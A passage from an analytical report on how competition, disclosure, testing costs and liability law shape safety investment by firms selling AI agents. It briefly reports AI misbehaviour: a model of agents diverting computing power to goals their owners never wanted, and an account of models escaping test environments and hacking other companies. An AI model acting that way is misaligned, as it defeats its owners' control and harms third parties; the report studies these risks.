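Tsoy's main model doesn't cover harm that firms leave others to bear, but a simple extension can. Suppose b falls when a firm shifts harm to customers or third parties, though the harm still occurs. If the firm shifts half of it, safety data falls by 29% and total preventable harm per unit sold rises by 41%. If the firm bears only 10% of the loss, as in the earlier refund example, its target for safety data would be 68% lower than if it bore the whole loss.

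In an appendix, Tsoy adds customer harm that firms don't pay for, which can reverse the finding that competing firms invest more than is best for market welfare. Under those formulas, ten firms with γ at 0.8 still invest too much if they pay for more than about 71% of the preventable losses, and too little if they pay for less. If they paid for 10% of those losses, their target would be 39% of the best level.

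These percentages are based on the assumption that more safety data could eventually prevent all customer harm. A safer product costs less to supply, so firms sell more of it. If some harm is unavoidable, that harm grows with sales.

It also matters whether the victims are customers or bystanders. Daughety and Reinganum assume that customers foresee their uncompensated losses and pay less for the product, so the firm bears those losses through a lower price. Bystanders don't buy the product, so they can't respond by paying less for it. In the SiriusXM example, the company could demand a discount from Sierra for an unreliable support agent, but a subscriber has no contract with Sierra to renegotiate.

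One possible remedy is to make the provider liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the usual argument from accident law that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party the rules do not expose to liability will invest too little in reducing it.

Tsoy reaches a different result when a regulator moves liability from the firms to the provider. The provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and total safety investment stays the same. This depends on the provider being able to negotiate over each firm's safety data as well as its fee, but a small software firm that accepts a provider's standard terms negotiates neither. Adding liability instead of moving it raises safety investment if more data can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost may mainly reduce sales, which leaves the firms with less reason to invest.

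### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Regulators could instead require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum can make a product less safe if it applies only to the firm that adapts the model.

In their model, a provider raises safety from zero to some level, and an application firm then raises it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies divide the revenue in shares they agreed on beforehand. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its cost.

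The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to a simple case. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and the companies split that revenue equally and have the same costs.

| Rule | Provider adds | Application firm adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
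| Product must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 changes what happens if the provider stops investing in safety, even though the product already reaches 0.50 without the rule. Without the rule, the application firm would still add only 0.25, and the provider would lose half its revenue. With the rule, the application firm must reach 0.49 on its own or abandon the product. If it stays, the provider saves its entire safety budget and loses only 2% of its revenue.

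A minimum of 0.38 reduces final safety more, by 24%. If the minimum were below 0.375, the provider would lose more revenue than it saved, so it would keep investing and safety would return to 0.50.

Laufer and colleagues also work through a case in which the companies renegotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces the 0.49 rule. The provider ends up with 88%, the application firm only breaks even, and final safety is again 0.49. They prove that some weak rule will backfire for any fixed split that gives both companies part of the revenue.

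Rules that bind both companies can make both better off, as the last row shows. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the resulting revenue, so without rules both invest too little. They could promise each other to invest more, but each would profit by breaking its promise. A legal minimum for both makes the promises credible. Laufer and colleagues then simulated 49,686 games in which companies also invest in performance, and again found that some rules help and others harm.

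Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The equations suggest two more specific reasons:

- **How the firm responds to the provider.** Tsoy's firms aim for a total and already make up any shortfall, so a minimum below k_m changes nothing. In the other model, the application firm adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives and makes up a shortfall only when a rule forces it to.
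- **When the companies agree on payment.** Laufer and colleagues' provider settles its share before investing and can then leave the work to the application firm. Tsoy's provider invests first, so a less safe model earns it a lower fee.

Firms that rent models can usually test them before paying, which better fits the order of events in Tsoy's model. A long contract that also covers future models would be closer to Laufer and colleagues' model. Even in Tsoy's model, a safety minimum set well above what firms would choose can make them give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market.

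Laufer and colleagues' model shows that rules can backfire depending on where regulators place them. It doesn't show that competition reduces safety, because the application firms in the model don't compete with one another.

### Competing on price or on quality

The effect of competition also depends on what buyers compare. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model two firms that pay the same provider to train its AI model further on the firms' own data (fine-tuning). More data makes a better product but costs more to prepare and process.

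If the provider's prices stay the same, stronger price competition leads both firms to use less data. They earn less on each sale, so they gain less from attracting customers with a better product. Stronger competition on quality leads both firms to use more data.

When price competition grows, the provider charges less for fine-tuning, which encourages firms to use more data. But Qian and colleagues find that when computing and data preparation are cheap, quality still falls, and customers can end up worse off despite paying lower prices. Falling computing costs therefore make a price war more likely to harm customers.

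Quality in this model doesn't mean safety, but firms would compete on safety too if buyers could compare how often agents make harmful errors.

Software firms may not welcome better comparisons. Qian and colleagues find that stronger quality competition always benefits customers and the provider but lowers the competing firms' profits, because each firm has to spend more to keep up with its rival.

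### What the models leave out

Autonomy is the most important omission from these supply-chain models when applying them to agents. The firms in the models choose how much to invest in safety or quality, and some also choose how much to sell, but none chooses whether an agent must ask for approval or how much of a customer's system it can reach. The models therefore can't show directly that competition makes firms relax approval requirements or give agents more access.

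A rough extension of Tsoy's model suggests why the omission matters. Suppose that removing approval prompts doubles b and changes nothing else. With β equal to 1, the firm would collect 41% more safety data, but its accident costs per task would still rise by 41%. Safety spending and harm can therefore rise together, so a vendor's safety budget alone is poor evidence that its safeguards have kept up. If most of the extra harm fell on other people, b would barely rise and the firm would have little reason to spend more.

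Competition could also encourage autonomy for the same reason that it encourages safety investment in Tsoy's model. Preventing accidents lowers a firm's costs and helps it take customers from rivals, and removing the employee who approves each of an agent's actions does the same.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer to treating autonomy as a choice. In its model, competing firms decide how many agents to run and how much to spend on verifying their work. Firms verify more when they run more agents, and when liability, insurance or reputation makes unverified risk expensive for them. Without that pressure, they run large numbers of unmonitored agents and leave society to bear the worst risks. A firm that pays for verification may still let agents act without approval, because it can check their work afterward.

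Another serious gap is that Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents decline smoothly as safety data grows. These simplifications may suit a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but they poorly describe an agent that works well for months and then deletes a live database, since ordinary training data may contain few examples of such a mistake. A small vendor could also go bankrupt before paying for the damage, which limits how much of the risk it considers.

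*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing power to tasks their owners never wanted. More diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each firm ignores its own effect on that chance because it is only one of many, so in the basic version of the model, firms can install too much AI capacity. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a firm that skimps on safety bears at least part of the loss from an accident.

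Pinter also finds that spending more on controlling agents doesn't always help. If every firm does so, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off. But these results depend on the assumption that agents value both profit and an unwanted goal, and there is little evidence on how large the problem might be. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion.

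Tsoy's formulas also require AI to have only a modest effect on the market, with neither the savings from AI nor the cost of accidents large enough to drive firms out. In the example with γ at 0.8, savings and accident costs together must be far below 60% of (1 − a − w) when there are two firms and far below 14% when there are ten, so the approximation is least reliable in markets with many firms.

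A travel agency's chatbot might meet this condition, because customer support is a small part of the cost of a holiday, but an agent that replaces employees and is a company's whole product probably doesn't. If extra investment could push a rival out of the market, Tsoy expects firms' spending to stop changing smoothly. Some firms might invest just enough to drive a rival out, while a firm leaving the market would invest nothing.

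In Tsoy's extension, a firm's target for safety data depends on its own sales, so the model can include firms of different sizes. With β equal to 1 and the same accident costs per sale, a firm that sells a quarter as much as its rival aims for half as much safety data. Unless the provider makes up the difference, the smaller firm's customers face twice the rate of preventable accidents that the rival's customers do.

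## What is known about safety spending at small software firms

In Tsoy's model, a firm with fewer sales invests less in safety. Testing that prediction would require data on what small software firms spend on safety, and reliable data is hard to find. Most of the available evidence covers large companies or measures something other than spending.

### Money spent, safeguards in place and safeguards disclosed

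HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had a security company try to break into its Breeze agents. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot had published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot presumably paid for this test and may have stronger safeguards because of it, but a buyer can't tell how strong they are.

Safety spending can also be a poor measure of a firm's safeguards. Making an agent ask before it deletes records is useful and costs almost nothing to build, while another firm might pay for extensive tests and never fix the faults they reveal. A small safety budget therefore doesn't prove that an agent is dangerous, and a firm that says nothing about safety may still have safeguards.

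Surveys of budgets and staff measure spending, at least approximately. Anthropic's study of API traffic measured which safeguards were in place, and Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index measures what developers disclose.

### What the best-known agents disclose

The 2025 edition of the index, published in February 2026, describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and correspondence with developers, without testing the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments. A blank field could mean that a firm has no safeguard or that it has never described the one it has.

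Staufer and colleagues chose the 30 from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills and general-purpose. Finally, the agent or its developer had to be prominent in at least one of these ways:

- The product had at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects.
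- The developer was worth at least $1 billion.
- The developer belonged to a leading industry group, had signed certain safety commitments or appeared in an earlier index of major model developers.

The index provides little information about small firms. A startup worth $20 million would usually need an already popular product to qualify. Agents that only write code or review contracts couldn't qualify, which excludes many products that application-layer firms sell.

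It does show how disclosure varies by type of product. The autonomy levels are those of Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, and the last column covers eight fields on safety:

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 during set-up, often 3 to 5 once running | 66% |

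Developers disclose less about the more autonomous types of product, but autonomy may not be the reason. The chat group includes products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which publish long safety documents for their models, so part of the difference between product types probably comes from who develops them.

According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy": ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from frontier labs. Of the 30 agents in the full index, 25 have no published internal safety results, and 23 have no public information about testing by outsiders.

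Even the count of four may be too high. For Claude Code, the index entry points to a section on agents in the safety document for Claude Opus 4.5, the underlying model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, who led the project, objected to this habit of documenting the model and neglecting the agent built on it. Staufer argued that critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model.

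Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft disclosed the most, but they don't break the results down by revenue or number of employees. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The general-purpose agent Manus and the agent from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI each had information in only one. Moonshot trains its own models, so firms that rent models aren't the only ones that disclose little.

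Counting the filled-in fields gives only a rough measure of safety. According to the University of Cambridge, one of the eight fields is for known incidents. Claude Code's entry in that field describes a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI. For a product with no incidents, the field would be blank unless the developer had publicly confirmed that there had been none.

Business software firms disclose more about conventional security than about AI safety. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance with a standard such as SOC 2, which covers protecting customers' data, but ten had no published AI safety framework. Staufer and colleagues observe that business platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. Keeping data confidential does not prevent an agent from taking a wrong action, such as cancelling the wrong account.

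Many of these platforms also leave safeguards to the customer. For seven of the 13 business agents, the public documents describe guardrails that customers can set up but no sandbox or similar containment. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but customers can build automatically triggered agents that run without approval. Two companies using the same product could therefore have very different protection, and the vendor's documents wouldn't show the difference.

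### A larger sample from a year earlier

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems available at the end of 2024. Only 13 of them (19%) had a public safety policy. Under 10% had published results from internal safety testing, and under 10% had results from external testing.

Half of the agents in the 2025 edition referred to a safety framework. The number with published safety results hardly changed between editions, from at most six of 67 (under 10%) to five of 30 (17%) with published internal results. The percentage rose mainly because the second sample was less than half as large and contained more prominent products.

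The two samples differ in other ways too. Eighteen of the 67 systems came from universities, which may have had less reason to write a corporate safety policy. If all 13 policies belonged to the 49 company products, 27% of those products would have had one. The AI Agent Index also reports that its researchers rewrote most of the questions and left only nine fields unchanged.

The 2024 AI Agent Index isn't a survey of small firms either. Casper and colleagues found agents by searching the web, academic papers, performance rankings and existing lists of agents, which would miss a small vendor that sells quietly to a few businesses. They also excluded many customer-service agents because those products didn't meet their definition of an agentic system. They found that most systems with published safety tests came from a few large companies, including the three frontier labs. This is consistent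 with small developers disclosing less, but it can't show that they test less.

Both editions are also getting old. Since the second one, for example, Cursor has published tests of its Auto-review feature.

### What surveys ask, and whom

Most surveys on AI security ask large companies how they protect themselves. For example, the venture-capital firm Lightspeed surveyed 200 chief security officers, all at large companies, for a list of security startups it produced with Fortune (2025). These officers can describe what buyers worry about, but not what a ten-person vendor spends on testing its agent.

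The organisations behind these surveys often have something to sell. Kroll, which advises companies on risk, and Felicis, a venture-capital firm, asked about money. NeuralTrust, which sells security products for agents, asked about safeguards in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, asked about staff, and BetaNews reported the results in *AI threats surge as security teams shrink*.

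| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll | Organisations with AI projects | Share of the AI budget spent on testing models or on using AI to test security | 13% on average |
| Felicis | Chief security officers | A dedicated "security for AI" budget | 78% had one, mostly of $100,000 to $1 million |
| NeuralTrust | Large companies | "Comprehensive security controls" | 29% had them |
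| BetaNews | 255 professionals | Full-time security employees | 68% had one or none |

These figures are imperfect measures of work on agent safety. Kroll's 13% covers both testing AI models and using AI to test ordinary security, so a company could reach it without testing an agent. In NeuralTrust's survey, two companies with identical controls might disagree about whether they were "comprehensive". Security staff mostly protect a company's own systems, so a startup with no security staff could still have engineers who test its agent carefully, while a company with a large security team might never examine what its agent does to customers' records.

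In Secureframe's survey, larger companies complied with an average of 3.2 security and privacy frameworks, and smaller ones with 1.6. These figures measure compliance work, which may or may not make an agent's errors less common.

*AI Safety Practices in Startups* (15 Research Lab, 2026), which covers 89 startups whose products include AI agents, comes closest to addressing this question. It found that 11% had a person or team dedicated to agent safety, and the typical engineering team spent four hours a month on it. Human approval was required for sensitive actions at 31% of the startups.

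There is little reason to trust these figures. The page lists no authors and includes neither the questionnaire nor the data. The startups were recruited through direct outreach and community partnerships, so they may not be typical, and the page recommends a particular safety tool. Its claim that founders underestimate risk fivefold also rests on a basic error. Founders who had not had an incident put the chance of one in the next six months at 12%, and the page compares this with the 62% of all the startups that had had an incident since launch. Those numbers cover different companies and different lengths of time.

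Good data on safety spending at small application-layer firms may not exist. A useful survey would sample vendors by revenue and ask each how much it spends on testing its agent, which of the agent's actions require approval, and how often the agent makes harmful errors. Vendors have little reason to volunteer their rates of harmful errors.

### Why size matters when testing is a fixed cost

There is still good theoretical reason to expect small firms to spend less, because much of the cost of testing an agent is the same for a firm of any size. Any firm that tests an agent has to list the harmful actions the agent could take, build a safe copy of the systems it works in, write the test cases and repeat the tests when the model changes.

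Suppose a proper testing programme costs $200,000 a year. The table shows what that means for a small and a large firm, using Intercom's price of $0.99 a case and the 25% gross margin that Bessemer found:

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Testing as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Testing as a share of gross profit | 40% | 0.04% |
| Testing cost per case | 10 cents | 0.01 cents |

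The burden is similar when measured in people. According to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*, the median startup has four employees at the seed stage, when it raises its first substantial outside money, so one full-time safety tester would be a quarter of the staff. At Series B, two funding rounds later, the average is 45 employees, and one tester would be about 2%.

Even at a burden of 10%, testing can be a good investment if it prevents large enough losses. If testing saved each firm 5% of its revenue in refunds, lost customers and legal claims, the small firm would save $100,000 and lose money on the programme, while the large firm would save $100 million. Testing would pay for itself at any firm with revenue above $4 million. If the firm saved only 0.5% of its revenue because the rest of the benefit went to other people, that threshold would rise to $40 million.

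The example exaggerates the large firm's advantage, because a company with $2 billion in revenue has more products to test and more customers with different systems. If safety costs $200,000 plus 1% of revenue, the small firm would spend 11% of its revenue on safety and the large firm just over 1%. The large firm's advantage would shrink from a thousandfold to about elevenfold, which is still considerable.

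Fixed costs can also discourage caution at large firms. *Sell First Fix Later*, an economic model of software quality, treats the ability to repair software after release as another fixed cost. Once a vendor has written a patch, sending it to a million customers costs hardly more than sending it to a hundred. A vendor in a larger market therefore has more reason to release a product early with more bugs and repair it later. In the model, a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society.

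That strategy suits faults a vendor can repair before they do much damage. It works badly for agents with permission to take irreversible actions, since a patch can't recall the wrong emails an agent has already sent.

### What a small firm can borrow or avoid

A small firm that rents a model from a frontier lab benefits from the lab's safety training and from tests that would cost far more than $200,000 to repeat. Staufer and colleagues point out that reliance on a few model families could also make evaluation simpler, because testers can concentrate on a handful of models.

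But the lab can't test every product built on its model. The risk depends on which tools the agent has and how much it may do alone, and the lab usually doesn't know either in advance. If a startup connects a well-tested model to a payments system with a badly designed refund tool, the model's safety document doesn't cover the risks of that combination. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about models alone may give buyers false assurance.

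Shared tools can cover some of what remains. HubSpot uses an existing package, PurpleLlama, as a protective layer around the model in Breeze, and OpenAI has published the code for its Auto-review feature. If tools like these cut the cost of the testing programme from $200,000 to $50,000, the small firm in the example would pay 2.5% of its revenue instead of 10%, though it would still have to define the harmful actions itself.

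A narrow product is also easier to test. An agent with three tools can use them in nine two-step sequences, including those that repeat a tool, while an agent with 30 tools has 900. Restricting where an agent can act also helps. Breeze mostly works inside a company's own databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. A small firm that sells a single-purpose agent might therefore spend much less on testing than a large platform and still have a safer product.

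Competition could erode this advantage. If a startup wins customers with a refund agent, they may soon ask for the agent to cancel subscriptions and change addresses too. Each new permission requires more testing, and revenue may not grow as fast as the testing does.

### What older studies found about competition and security

Economists have studied how competition affects security in software and in hospitals. None of the studies is about AI agents, but all are about something that customers struggle to judge before they buy.

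*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) measured how long software vendors took to fix security flaws. Several vendors often have the same flaw, for instance because they use the same code, and the number who share it varies from flaw to flaw. The researchers used this variation to separate two pressures. When direct rivals had the same flaw, customers could see who was slow to fix it, and patches arrived about 52 days sooner on average. The threat that any other vendor's patch could alert attackers to the flaw sped up patches by about 24 days.

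Larger sellers also released patches sooner. A 10% increase in sales was associated with a patch arriving about two and a half days earlier, as one would expect if writing a patch is a fixed cost.

The day counts come from this early version. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) confirmed that both direct rivals and vendors in other markets affected how quickly firms released patches. The study measures the repair of known flaws, so it can't show whether competing vendors wrote safer software in the first place.

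*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) examined 586 web browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. It found that vendors responded faster when fewer companies held more of the market, although the effect was weaker when one company dominated. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found the same pattern in data from 2009 to 2018.

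Jo's explanation is a model in which browsers are free and compete only on security. With n equal firms, each firm's investment is:

s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1) / n² × a / φ)

Here B is the share of users who never switch browsers, a is the revenue from each user and φ reflects the cost of security. A monopolist invests nothing because its users can't switch to another browser. Investment is highest with two firms and 40% lower with ten, which is close to the fall in the earlier example based on Tsoy's model. Loyal users also reduce investment, by 29% if half of all users never switch.

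Jo and Arora et al. can both be right because they define competition differently. Arora et al. counted vendors with the same flaw, whose responses are easy to compare. Jo measured how concentrated one market was, and a firm with a small share of it has fewer users over whom to spread the cost of security.

The evidence from hospitals is more worrying. *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, 2012) studied about 200 data breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011. It compared 380 urban areas using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares. Five hospitals of equal size score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and four score 4 × 25² = 2,500.

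Each 100-point rise in the index went with about 5% fewer breaches, after allowing for differences in population, income, number of hospital beds and state disclosure laws. A market with four hospitals of equal size would therefore have about a quarter fewer breaches than one with five.

Gaynor and colleagues suggest that competing hospitals move money from data protection, which patients can't see, to things patients can see. In support, they found that hospitals in competitive areas were more likely to train doctors and to be affiliated with medical schools. But teaching hospitals may hold more data and attract more thieves, which would lead to more breaches even without any cut in security.

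The study also compares different places instead of following the same market as competition changed, so some unmeasured feature of competitive cities could explain the result. Hospital-level estimates were in the same direction, but five out of six were not statistically significant.

Patients do seem to react once they learn of a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2015), in *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, found that hospitals with more breached records had fewer outpatient visits and admissions, though the effect was significant only in competitive markets. Competition thus let patients punish a hospital for a breach, but only after it had happened.

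Professional buyers may not be much better at judging security in advance. Marti (2024) found that American healthcare providers barely responded to exposed vulnerabilities when choosing technology. They mostly followed their purchasing groups or the leading hospitals nearby, even though their choice of product affected their risk of a breach.

Differences in what customers can see probably explain much of the conflict between the patching and hospital studies. Once a flaw is public, customers can see how long each vendor takes to fix it, so competing vendors have a reason to fix it quickly. Patients can't compare how well hospitals protect their records before a breach, so a hospital doesn't lose patients by cutting its security budget.

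Some failures of AI agents are easier for customers to notice than others. When an agent deletes a live database, the customer notices at once, and rivals can advertise that their agents would have asked first. But a business may never find out that its support agent wrongly rejects one refund in 50, so a vendor under pressure from rivals could, without losing sales, cut the testing that would have caught the mistake.

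## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A vendor that loses no customers over a hidden mistake may still have to pay for it once someone finds out. How much it pays depends on its contract, the law and its insurance.

A hypothetical company sells subscriptions and uses a vendor's support agent, which runs on a rented model. The agent handles 10,000 cases a month at $0.99 each. After the company changes its refund policy, the agent pays $250,000 to people who had no right to a refund, and the company can't get the money back. The agent also emails some subscribers' account details to strangers. The company spends $150,000 investigating the leak and warning subscribers, and thieves use the details to steal $200,000 from them. The losses total $600,000.

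### What the contract leaves the vendor to pay

Contracts for business software commonly cap what the vendor can owe a customer at one year's fees, which here would be $118,800. The vendor's loss share then falls as the loss grows:

| Company's loss | Vendor's share at $0.99 a case | Vendor's share at $0.40 a case |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 100% | 96% |
| $400,000 | 30% | 12% |
| $5 million | 2.4% | 1% |

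A price war therefore reduces what the vendor stands to lose, although a wrong refund costs the company as much as before.

In the earlier pricing example, the vendor's incentives were right when its share of the losses matched its share of the savings, just under 25%. This company saves $4 of staff time per case, or $480,000 a year. A one-year cap gives the vendor the right share of a single $480,000 loss, but too small a share of any larger one.

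The cap also weakens the vendor's reasons to keep permissions narrow. If connecting the agent to more systems raises the worst likely loss from $400,000 to $5 million, the vendor's maximum bill stays at $118,800, and the company using the agent bears all of the extra risk. The vendor still has a reason to make errors rarer, but not to reduce a loss that would still exceed the cap.

A disclaimer can remove even the capped amount. For example, a contract might state that the agent makes mistakes and require the customer to check its work. A customer that bought the agent to avoid checking each case would then bear the risk of letting it work unchecked.

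Contracts also deal with claims from outsiders, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal bill. A vendor might indemnify its customers against copyright claims but require them to indemnify it against claims about their own data. The table follows the $600,000 through several outcomes:

| What happens afterwards | Vendor pays | Company pays | Model provider pays | Subscribers bear |
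|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody brings a claim | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| The company recovers the capped amount | $118,800 | $281,200 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Subscribers also recover from the company | $118,800 | $481,200 | $0 | $0 |
| Subscribers recover from the vendor instead | $318,800 | $281,200 | $0 | $0 |
| The vendor then passes half its bill to the model provider | $159,400 | $281,200 | $159,400 | $0 |

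The cap doesn't bind the subscribers, because they never signed the contract. If they can sue the vendor directly, its share of the loss rises from 20% to 53%. But if the company has agreed to indemnify the vendor against such claims, the company has to cover that $200,000. The model provider pays only if someone can show that the model was at fault, and the provider's own contract with the vendor may contain another cap.

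Competition could improve these terms. Raising the cap to $600,000 would expose the vendor to another $481,200. If its agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss that large each year, the higher cap would cost it about $2,400 a year on average. A rival whose agent has a 5% chance would pay about $24,000. A high cap is therefore cheaper for a reliable vendor to offer, and buyers could treat it as evidence of reliability. Competition will have this effect only if buyers compare caps as closely as they compare prices and resolution rates.

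### Companies answer for what their chatbots tell people

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own mistakes. The case concerned a refund for a bereavement fare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

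Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

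The ruling doesn't settle whether the vendor could be liable. Nobody sued the chatbot's maker, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether contract terms could have protected the airline. The tribunal hears small claims, and courts don't have to follow its decisions.

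According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Google supplies both the model and the product, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a model provider and a software firm.

Both rulings concern false statements, and the law is less settled on harm from an agent's actions. An agent with a refund tool, for example, might have paid Moffatt immediately, leaving the airline to recover the money from its vendor. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, August 2026) found no clear legal answer to the question in its title.

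### When a vendor can be liable as its customer's agent

The lawsuit against Workday, which sells human-resources software, bears more directly on the vendor's liability. It is partly about whether screening job applicants for its customers made Workday their agent in the legal sense, meaning a person or company that acts on another's behalf.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

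In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for Northern California let part of the case proceed. American employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that if employers let Workday's tools reject applicants, Workday could be liable as their agent. She considered it irrelevant that software did the rejecting, because liability under these laws depends on the task the employer delegated.

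Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because its product takes no part in the decision. At the hearing, Lin also asked about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. Employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they couldn't be guilty of intentional discrimination, and if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable.

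This early ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. In May 2025, the court let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim nationwide, but only if their applications had gone through AI features that an employer had turned on.

In June 2026, Judge Lin let most of the newer claims against Workday proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that California's discrimination law could apply to people and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday calls the claims false and denies that its tools make hiring decisions. Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026) reported in November that the applicants had proved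 none of their claims. The court will consider on 9 March 2027 whether the case can continue as a full class action.

The reasoning won't easily apply to wrong refunds, because it depends on laws that expressly cover an employer's agents. In hiring, though, it gives vendors a reason to limit autonomy, because a tool that judges applicants itself exposes its vendor to more liability than one that applies the employer's rules. But a vendor could respond by asking customers to fill in more settings, so that the decisions look like the customers' own, without making the product any fairer.

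Mobley's case also shows how hard it is to get evidence from a vendor. Strydom reports that the court refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of that data, and the court found in July that Workday couldn't freely open the password-protected accounts that held it. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one tool confidential, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results for legal advice. So even when a vendor tests its product carefully, an injured person may be unable to use the results in court.

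### California closes one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted by itself. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it could cover the model provider, the vendor and the company in the refund example.

AB 316 stops both the vendor and the company from blaming the software alone, but it does not decide how to divide the damages. Maggy Krell, the legislator who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which is closer to its likely effect on a lawsuit. The injured person still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as negligence. Defendants can still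 argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame. For example, the vendor might blame the company's refund settings, and the company might blame the vendor's testing.

### What Europe's new product law covers

The European Union's revised product liability law makes the vendor liable more directly. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

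The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Pays $250,000 in wrong refunds | No, because the loss is purely financial and falls on a company |
| Sends subscribers' details to strangers | Usually not, because it covers destroyed or corrupted data, not leaked data |
| Deletes a subscriber's family photos | Yes, if a defect caused the deletion |
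| Deletes a car-rental company's bookings, as happened to PocketOS's customers | No, because the data was for professional use |

Almost none of the $600,000 would qualify. Subscribers might recover for the leak if it caused a medically recognised psychological injury. They could also turn to European data-protection law, which the directive leaves intact.

For harm that the directive does cover, several of its rules strengthen the injured person's position:

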